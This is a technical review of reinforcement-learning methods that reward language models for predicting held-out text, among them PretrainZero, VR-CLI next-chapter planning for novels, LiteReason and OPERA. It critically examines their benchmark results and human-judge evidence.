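The reward is zero for a span that the model always or never recovers, and highest, at 0.875, for one that it recovers once in eight attempts. Training therefore favours spans that are difficult but possible to recover. The recovery rate measures this difficulty more directly than entropy does.

At each step, the model chose eight spans in each of 32 paragraphs, giving 256 exercises and 2,048 attempted answers. Over 2,000 steps, that comes to 512,000 hidden spans, close to the 524,000 sentences in RLPT. The Qwen models had no cold start, but SmolLM3-3B was first trained on random spans for 100 steps.

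The next table compares PretrainZero with the same kind of reinforcement learning on randomly chosen spans of text. Each score is the mean of four results: a mathematics average, SuperGPQA, MMLU-Pro and BBEH (a set of hard reasoning tasks).

| | Untouched | Random spans | PretrainZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.36 | 35.41 | 39.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.07 | 40.96 | 42.78 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.88 | 40.38 | 43.55 |
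| SmolLM3-3B | 16.23 | 20.25 | 23.41 |
| Qwen3-4B, each version after RLVR | 37.90 | 38.43 | 40.46 |

Before RLVR, training to predict random spans raised the average score by 1.5 to 4.0 points, and PretrainZero, which chooses the spans, added another 1.8 to 4.2. On average, choosing the spans added about as much as the rest of the method. PretrainZero beat random spans on all four models, and its lead on MMLU-Pro ranged from 2.7 to 9.7 points, too large to be explained by sampling error on a test of that size.

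Answer format explains less of these gains than it does in the RLPT experiments. Without further training, Qwen3-8B scored 59.19 on MMLU-Pro here, compared with 42.11 in the tests by Li and colleagues and 56.73 in the Qwen team's few-shot test. PretrainZero raised the score to 64.28. Longer answers don't seem to explain the gains. Xing and colleagues found that response length on a sample of MMLU-Pro questions stayed about the same during training.

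The baseline of random spans is weaker than it could be, because random single tokens had done better in Xing and colleagues' preliminary tests. The PretrainZero prompt also asks for short, moderately difficult answers that are as unique as possible, so even an untrained model would probably choose better spans than random selection would. Xing and colleagues do not report a version with this prompt but no reward for choosing, which would show whether learning to choose matters. The reward may also favour half-remembered facts, since Wikipedia was already in the models' pretraining data and a model could sometimes recall a hidden name without working it out.

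The other baselines are of little use for judging PretrainZero because both made Qwen3-8B worse. Continued pretraining on Wikipedia cut the model's average score from 37.07 to 12.32 and left its MMLU-Pro score close to random guessing. Training it to fill gaps without reasoning lowered the average to 26.80.

After 400 steps of RLVR on general questions, PretrainZero's lead over Qwen3-4B without prediction training shrank from 7.3 to 2.6 points, and its lead over the model trained on random spans shrank from 4.2 to 2.0. The random-span model was then only 0.5 points ahead of the one without prediction training, so most of the remaining benefit came from the choice of spans. PretrainZero without RLVR (39.61) also scored higher than Qwen3-4B with only RLVR (37.90), though Xing and colleagues used a batch one-eighth the size of that in the original RLVR recipe.

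### Changing the weight of each token

Developers can also change how much a model learns from each token without having it write any reasoning. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that next-token prediction is already a kind of reinforcement learning. Suppose the model samples a token from its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1/p if it picks the real token, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. The average update is then the same as in ordinary next-token prediction. For example, a real token with a probability of 0.2 earns a reward of 5, but the model picks it only a fifth of the time, so the larger reward offsets the rarer picks.

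They then change the reward for the real token to:

reward = (1/p)^((1 − p)^β)

With β = 0, this is the ordinary reward, which is 2 at p = 0.5. At the same p, the reward is 2.28 with β = −0.25 and 1.63 with β = 0.5. A negative β therefore pushes the model harder towards the real token and makes its predictions more concentrated, which Wu and colleagues call precision. A positive β leaves more probability for alternatives. In other versions, they give a reward of 0.1 to wrong tokens among the model's 100 most likely choices, or a penalty of 0.1 to tokens outside them.

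They trained models from scratch on 500 billion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens with more reasoning content. The largest model had 20 billion parameters, of which about one billion were active for each token. Its average score on 19 tests was 60.36 with the precision setting (β = −0.25), 59.53 with ordinary training and 59.38 with β = 0.5. In mathematics, its chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts rose from 63.1% to 66.8% with the precision setting. Rewarding wrong tokens to which the model gave high probability raised it to 67.1%, so the gain did not require greater precision.

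Wu and colleagues conclude that precision also gives later reinforcement learning a better start. Their results for the four-billion-parameter model don't clearly support this. After 1,000 steps of RLVR, its average over six mathematics tests was 20.49 with ordinary pretraining, 21.34 with the precision setting and 21.37 with β = 0.5. The precision setting scored higher than β = 0.5 at every earlier checkpoint, but not at the last. About 0.6 points of the precision setting's 0.85-point gain over ordinary pretraining came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. For the ten-billion-parameter model, they report the best results from penalising unlikely tokens.

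The method needs no written thoughts, so it should take little more compute than ordinary pretraining. Even a 1-point gain could therefore be worthwhile if it persisted across repeated runs.

### Text or reward design?

Some experiments change only the text, while others keep the text and change the reward or the target. The sizes of their effects are only roughly comparable because the averages cover different tests.

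| Kept the same | Changed | Difference in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RLP, Qwen3-1.7B | Six collections of text | 1.9 |
| RLP, Qwen3-1.7B, CrossThink | Mathematics, science or both | 1.2 |
| Web text, Qwen3-1.7B after a cold start | RPT or RLPT | 3.6 |
| OmniMATH, Qwen3-1.7B | RPT or RLP | 1.7 |
| CrossThink, Qwen3-1.7B | RPT or RLP | 6.8 |
| Mathematical solutions, 30B model before RLVR | RPT or RLPT | 0.4 |
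| Wikipedia, four models | Random spans or PretrainZero | 1.8 to 4.2 |

The design of the reward and targets explains more of the variation than the choice of text does. However, the largest difference, 6.8 points, comes from a comparison in which RPT started from a base model and had few scored tokens. No study has tested several rewards on several texts with the same model, which would properly separate the two effects.

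The effect of the text also depends on the reward. RPT training on competition mathematics raised MMLU-Pro scores, while RPT training on web text lowered them, though the starting models also differed. RLP's results varied little between collections, perhaps because its reward is graded.

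## Does anything carry over to long-form or creative writing?

Training a model to predict held-out text can improve fiction writing, but so far the evidence comes from models trained on fiction. In small tests, professional writers preferred chapters based on plans from a model trained to predict held-out chapters of novels. Whether training on general text would also help is unknown.

The benchmark scores for RPT, RLP and RLPT all come from short-answer tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, so they are not evidence for or against an effect on long-form or creative writing.

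Reinforcement learning on text prediction may improve creative writing, because better reasoning can lead to better writing. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B creative-writing prompts and reasoning written by stronger models. Its score on the creative-writing part of the Arena Hard benchmark rose from 25.7 to 26.3, 27.6 or 31.8, depending on which model wrote the reasoning. But reasoning that helps a model predict the next token may not help it plan a story. Training on prediction could even make stories worse, because it rewards the expected continuation and good fiction is often surprising.

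### Predicting the next chapter of a novel

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) introduced VR-CLI and a task called next-chapter prediction. The model receives about 6,000 tokens of information about a novel and must plan the next chapter, which averages about 2,500 tokens.

| Story information | Average tokens | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch of the whole story | 787 | Summaries of every chapter, condensed by Llama 3.3 70B |
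| Summary of the story so far | 676 | Summaries of the earlier chapters, condensed by the same model |
| Sheets on the three main characters | 2,073 | Earlier chapters |
| Previous chapter | 2,466 | The novel |
| Synopsis of the next chapter | 154 | SuperSummary, a study-guide website |

The model doesn't have to invent the plot, because the sketch covers the whole book, including later chapters, and the synopsis outlines what happens next. For a chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, the synopsis includes Peter telling Carl that his son is missing. The model has to work out details like the one in the novel, where Carl hears Peter's own voice on the phone although the two men have hardly ever spoken.

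A reasoning model reads the story information, writes out its reasoning and ends with a plan for the chapter. A story generator then writes the chapter from the story information and the plan. Both start as copies of the same Qwen 2.5 model, with either three or seven billion parameters. Training changes only the reasoning model, so any improvement in the chapters has to come through the plan.

### Scoring a plan against the real chapter

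To score a plan, the generator reads the real next chapter and assigns a probability to each of its tokens, once with the plan in its prompt and once without. Gurung and Lapata then compare the two perplexities:

improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without the plan)

They convert the improvement into a reward in four steps. It is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from there up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and 1 from 2% upwards. Suppose the real chapter has a perplexity of 20.0 without a plan:

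| Perplexity with the plan | Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20.1 | −0.5% | 0 |
| 19.9 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 19.7 | 1.5% | 0.9 |
| 19.5 | 2.5% | 1 |

These small percentages apply to every token, so they compound. For a 2,500-token chapter, a 1.5% improvement makes the whole text more than 10¹⁶ times as likely.

For each chapter, the reasoning model writes 16 plans, and GRPO reinforces those with above-average rewards. In early tests, the untrained 7B model's plans made the real chapter slightly less likely on average (−0.06%). The low first threshold gives the model some reward early in training, when large improvements are rare.

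The reward resembles RLP's rise in log-probability, but unlike in RLP, the comparison with no plan affects training. If all 16 plans make the real chapter less likely, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them, whereas RLP would still reinforce the plans that reduce its likelihood least.

### Thirty recent novels

A model that had memorised a novel could quote the real chapter in its plan and earn a high reward. To guard against this, Gurung and Lapata used 30 novels published in or after 2024. This works well for Llama 3.3, whose training data ends in December 2023. It is less certain for Qwen 2.5, which was released in 2024, although they found little evidence that it had been trained on the books. They also left out sequels and retellings of older stories, so that each book contained everything the model needed.

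Twenty-two novels were used for training, four for choosing the best version of the model and four for testing. Removing very long and very short chapters, and those at the start and end of each book, left 1,004 chapters for training and 181 for testing. No novel appeared in more than one group, so a model could not do well just by learning a test novel's style or plot during training.

Gurung and Lapata compared the trained planner with three alternatives. In the first, the generator wrote the chapter without a plan. In the second, an untrained copy of the model wrote the plan. In the third, they fine-tuned the generator on the real chapters with supervised learning and had it write without a plan.

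### What the judges preferred

The judges were native English speakers who worked in creative writing, recruited through Prolific. For each comparison, a judge saw the story information and two versions of the next chapter, and chose the better one on five qualities and overall. This took about half an hour. Gurung and Lapata used five chapters from each test novel, which gives 20 comparisons for each pair of methods, with one judgement per comparison. The table gives the trained 7B planner's wins, losses and ties, calculated from the paper's percentages.

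| | Against no plan | Against an untrained planner | Against supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 9–8–3 | 10–6–4 | 17–2–1 |
| Characters | 7–8–5 | 8–5–7 | 17–2–1 |
| Creativity | 13–3–4 | 12–5–3 | 16–3–1 |
| Development | 9–8–3 | 10–5–5 | 17–2–1 |
| Language | 12–3–5 | 10–7–3 | 16–2–2 |
| **Overall** | 13–4–3 | 11–6–3 | 18–2–0 |

Gurung and Lapata's headline percentages leave out ties. Judges preferred the trained planner's chapters to those written without a plan in 76.5% of comparisons (13 of 17). With the three ties included, the planner's chapters won 65% (13 of 20).

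The untrained planner is the best baseline for judging the training, because both methods use a plan. Gurung and Lapata describe their model as "overwhelmingly preferred" to every baseline, but it beat the untrained planner only 11–6. If the judges had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The 13–4 result against no plan is stronger evidence, since a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty.

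The 18–2 win over supervised fine-tuning is too lopsided to be luck, but the baseline was poor. The fine-tuned generator often repeated itself, and its chapters lost 17–3 to the untrained generator's. Gurung and Lapata suspect that it overfitted and would have done better with far more than 1,004 chapters.

The trained planner only tied with no plan on plot, characters and development, where a plan should help most. It clearly won on creativity and language, which is also odd because the same generator wrote the prose in both cases.

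Judges also agreed least about language. To measure agreement, Gurung and Lapata had three judges assess each of 20 comparisons between the untrained planner and no plan. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.06 for language, 0.10 for characters, 0.18 for plot, 0.19 for development, 0.21 overall and 0.22 for creativity. Gurung and Lapata call this fair agreement and point out that these two methods should be the hardest to tell apart. Still, agreement was low and the results relied on only one judgement per comparison, so different judges could easily have changed the closer results.

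The 3B planner did less well. It won 9–8 against no plan and 10–6 against the untrained planner, but lost to the untrained planner on creativity (5–8) and language (6–8). Gurung and Lapata suggest that larger models learn more useful reasoning for this task, though two model sizes and 20 comparisons per pair are limited evidence.

They also claim that the effect is stronger in science fiction and fantasy. The science-fiction result seems to rest on five chapters of one novel, where the 7B planner beat no plan every time. Without those chapters, its overall record against no plan would be 8–4, with three ties. In fantasy, its record was 4–4. Fantasy gained the least from training on the automatic measure, where the improvement rose by 0.61 percentage points, compared with 0.64 in romance, 0.93 in historical fiction and 1.00 in science fiction.

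### Does a more likely chapter mean a better one?

VR-CLI assumes that a plan that makes the real chapter more likely will also help a model write a better chapter. One argument for this is that the real chapters are good targets, because judges in early tests almost always preferred them to anything the models wrote.

Gurung and Lapata also found that plans with a larger improvement tended to produce the chapters that judges preferred. The rank correlation was 0.33 over 60 comparisons, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This relationship is weak and explains about 11% of the variation in ranks. The comparisons use each of the same 20 chapters three times, so they contain less information than 60 independent ones would.

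The main argument against the assumption is that a story can continue well in many ways. Suppose one plan has Peter phone Carl about his missing son, as in the novel, and another has him go to Carl's house. The second plan might make a better scene, but it gets a lower reward because it makes the text of the novel's phone call less likely.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, counters that a likelihood reward doesn't assume that the real continuation is the only valid story. A different plan can still earn a partial reward, which an exact-match rule would not allow. But GRPO compares plans for the same chapter, so a good plan that departs from the book still tends to earn less than one that follows it. The synopsis limits this problem by fixing the main events in advance. Without it, the model would have much more freedom to make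 good plans that differ from the book, and those plans would tend to earn less reward.

The reward can also favour plans that few writers would want. Gurung and Lapata print two plans for a chapter of *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, in which girls at a home for unwed mothers cast a spell to pass one girl's constant vomiting on to a doctor. The untrained 7B model's plan sets out the scenes in a sensible order and gave an improvement of 1.50%. The trained model's plan gave a larger improvement, 2.58%, though it mentions the spell and then gives the chapter one ending after another, including a jump forward in time and a reunion between a mother and her daughter. It also repeats that the chapter ends with a sense of closure.

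Training also led the 7B model to copy more from the story information. The share of three-word sequences in its reasoning that did not appear there fell from 61% to 30%. Repeating names and facts probably helps the generator predict them, whether or not the plan is good.

### A reward for specific plans

In a follow-up, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, confirmed that this was a general problem. Models trained with the original reward drifted towards generic writing advice, such as that the chapter is interesting. They changed the reward to penalise plans that would suit any book:

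reward = improvement on the real next chapter − 0.5 × improvement on a random chapter from another book

If a vague plan improves the real chapter by 1.5% and the random one by 1.4%, its reward is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. A specific plan that improves the real chapter equally but makes the random one 0.2% worse earns 1.6, twice as much.

The change made the plans much more varied. The ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.046 to 0.136 in the plans and from 0.072 to 0.087 in the reasoning. But Gurung and colleagues did not ask judges to compare chapters produced with the two rewards, so it is unclear whether the more specific plans led to better chapters.

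### Replacing some of the reasoning with latent tokens

In the follow-up, Gurung and colleagues mainly aimed to reduce the computation needed to reason about long stories. Their method, LiteReason, lets a model replace parts of its written reasoning with latent tokens, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that the model passes back to itself without turning them into words.

To skip a step, the model writes a tag containing a number, such as 5. A small added network then turns the model's internal state into a vector and feeds it back as if it were the next token. This happens five times, and then the model goes back to writing words.

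To train the added network, Gurung and colleagues sampled five pieces of reasoning for each chapter and kept those with a positive reward. They replaced 10% or 25% of the sentences with tags and trained the network to produce vectors that helped the model predict the remaining sentences. They then trained the rest of the model with reinforcement learning, and it learned when to use the tags. After each pass through the data, they updated the added network to match the model's new reasoning.

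| 7B planner | Contrastive improvement (%) | Tokens generated | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.067 | 832 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | 0.666 | 721 | 6.5 |
| LiteReason | 0.478 | 193 | 1.8 |

Contrastive improvement is the new reward measured on the test novels. LiteReason achieved 69% of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with 73% fewer tokens. It also cut the tokens generated during training from 109 million to 55 million. LiteReason's speed advantage is smaller when the computer works on many plans at once, where it takes 0.23 seconds per plan compared with 0.42. Two earlier latent-reasoning methods, COCONUT and CoLaR, reached contrastive improvements of only 0.083 and 0.118.

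Gurung and colleagues then repeated the human test, with 20 comparisons for each pair of five methods. Judges ranked chapters from the planner with written reasoning first and those from LiteReason second. CoLaR, the untrained planner and another latent method followed, clearly behind. This second result also favours training on hidden chapters, but it comes from the same research group and uses the same novels.

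### Success on one task is not transfer

Both studies tested their models on the task they were trained on, which was planning a novel's next chapter from the same kind of information, though the test novels were new. The results show that held-out-text rewards can work for a creative task, but not that predicting general text makes a model a better writer. They also don't show whether the trained model writes better prose, because the untrained generator wrote every chapter.

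A test of transfer would take a model trained by RPT, RLP or RLPT on general text and have people compare its stories or essays with those of its starting model. Gurung and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from novels to mathematics and general knowledge:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM-Hard | AIME25 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 11.3 | 78.7 |
| After reinforcement learning on next chapters | 27.3 | 10.0 | 78.8 |
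| After LiteReason on next chapters, using latent tokens | 26.5 | 7.3 | 76.7 |

GSM-Hard is a set of word problems with difficult calculations, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU. Ordinary reinforcement learning on chapters made almost no difference to any of the scores. (The drop on AIME25 is less than one problem out of 30.) Unlike the base models that RLP and RLPT improved, this model had already been through post-training, so it probably had less to gain from learning to answer properly. The training set was also small and narrow, with 1,004 chapters from 22 novels, which may have limited the gains.

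In the same paper, Gurung and colleagues trained separate models to detect plot holes in short stories, rewarding correct yes-or-no answers, and accuracy rose from 57% to 89%. They did not report whether a model trained to predict next chapters also became better at finding plot holes. That would have been a closer test of whether learning to predict stories helps a model understand them.

### Likelihood rewards for other kinds of writing

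Similar rewards can work with ordinary instruction data, where each prompt comes with a reference answer. In *NOVER* (2025), the model writes eight responses to each prompt, and the training program measures how likely the reference answer is after the reasoning in each one. For open-ended tasks, the response whose reasoning makes the reference answer most likely gets a reward of 1, the next gets 7/8, and so on down to 1/8. Ranking the responses avoids fixed thresholds like those in VR-CLI.

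The formula also adjusts for the length of the reasoning, and this adjustment seems to favour longer reasoning. If the reference answer has an average log-probability of −2 per token, its adjusted perplexity (lower is better) is 1.43 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.29 after 1,000. A separate reward for efficient reasoning has the opposite effect.

One of the tests uses SS-GEN, a collection of stories about social situations. Every method below the first row, except Qwen's own post-trained version, trained on 4,070 of the stories. The test used 508 others.

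| SS-GEN score (%) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted to reason | 14.8 | 33.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.1 | 37.9 |
| NOVER | 41.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen's own post-trained version | 21.3 | 67.7 |

NOVER beat supervised fine-tuning by 22 points on the smaller model and 13 on the larger. But Qwen's post-trained 7B model scored 17 points higher than NOVER, so ordinary post-training can improve story writing more than this reward did. As with VR-CLI, the training and test stories came from the same collection.

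OPERA combines two rewards based on a reference answer. One ranks the responses to a prompt by how likely each makes the reference answer. The other counts the reasoning steps that contain a word such as "wait" or "but" and make the reference answer more likely. After supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples of reasoning, Jiang and colleagues used these rewards for reinforcement learning on writing tasks and school mathematics problems. Language models scored the writing tests.

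| Qwen3-8B | HelloBench, completion | HelloBench, generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 35.8 | 37.1 | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.7 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| Then the ranking reward only | 38.9 | 41.6 | 71.3 | 77.2 |
| Then both rewards (OPERA) | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| Then a rubric reward instead | 32.5 | 45.1 | 71.5 | 76.4 |

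The ranking reward alone, the closest to VR-CLI, barely changed the scores after supervised fine-tuning. With both rewards, one HelloBench score rose by 7.8 points and scores on the other three tests rose by at most 1.6. The 7.8-point gain would be about 2 points on HelloBench's original scale, which Jiang and colleagues stretch by a factor of four.

Their main result is a 22.5-point gain on WritingBench for Llama-3.1-8B. Supervised fine-tuning produced 21.7 of those points and reinforcement learning only 0.8. The fine-tuning examples came from Qwen3-32B, a larger model, so most of the gain probably reflects what Llama learned from that model.

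Jiang and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.58 between their ranking reward and the preferences of strong language models. This is higher than VR-CLI's 0.33, but that figure measures agreement with people.

A reward can use a reference answer without measuring likelihood. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a language model extracts checkable points of content and style from the reference, and a program tests whether each response satisfies them. This should penalize different wording less than a likelihood reward does. A good story could still score lower if its events differed from those in the reference.

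### Judge models and methods without training

A quality judge doesn't need a reference text, so it doesn't penalise good stories for differing from one. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trains a reward model on pairs of texts in which one is preferred, then gives equal weight to the reward model's quality score, the text's length and its format. The risk is that the model learns what the judge rewards rather than how to write well. Jiang and colleagues list known biases of language-model judges, such as favouring text in their own style. In their tests, the 32-billion-parameter LongWriter-Zero model scored 77.4 on WritingBench, close to OPERA's 78.2, but only 51.1 on Creative Writing V3, well below the unmodified Qwen3-8B.

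The rubric reward in the OPERA experiment is a more direct comparison because it used the same starting model. The likelihood-based rewards beat it on all four tests, by 1.4 to 6.4 points. This suggests that a reference answer can be at least as useful as a rubric, though other language models scored both.

Some of the benefit of a trained planner may also be available without training. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) have a model keep a structured record of each character's situation, past events and narrative promises not yet fulfilled. The model updates the record after every chapter and can look up earlier passages. Judge models only evaluate the finished stories.

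In stories of about 10,000 words by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this cut contradictions per 10,000 words from 9.3 to 6.4 and raised the quality score from 8.7 to 9.0, compared with writing the story in one go. With GPT-5.6 Luna, contradictions fell from 8.0 to 6.8, but an ordinary running summary did slightly better, at 6.7.

The story information in VR-CLI serves a similar purpose, but Gurung and Lapata prepared it from finished novels. Neither next-chapter study compared the trained planner with a system that keeps its own record as it writes. That comparison would matter to anyone writing a new book, because they have no finished text to summarise.
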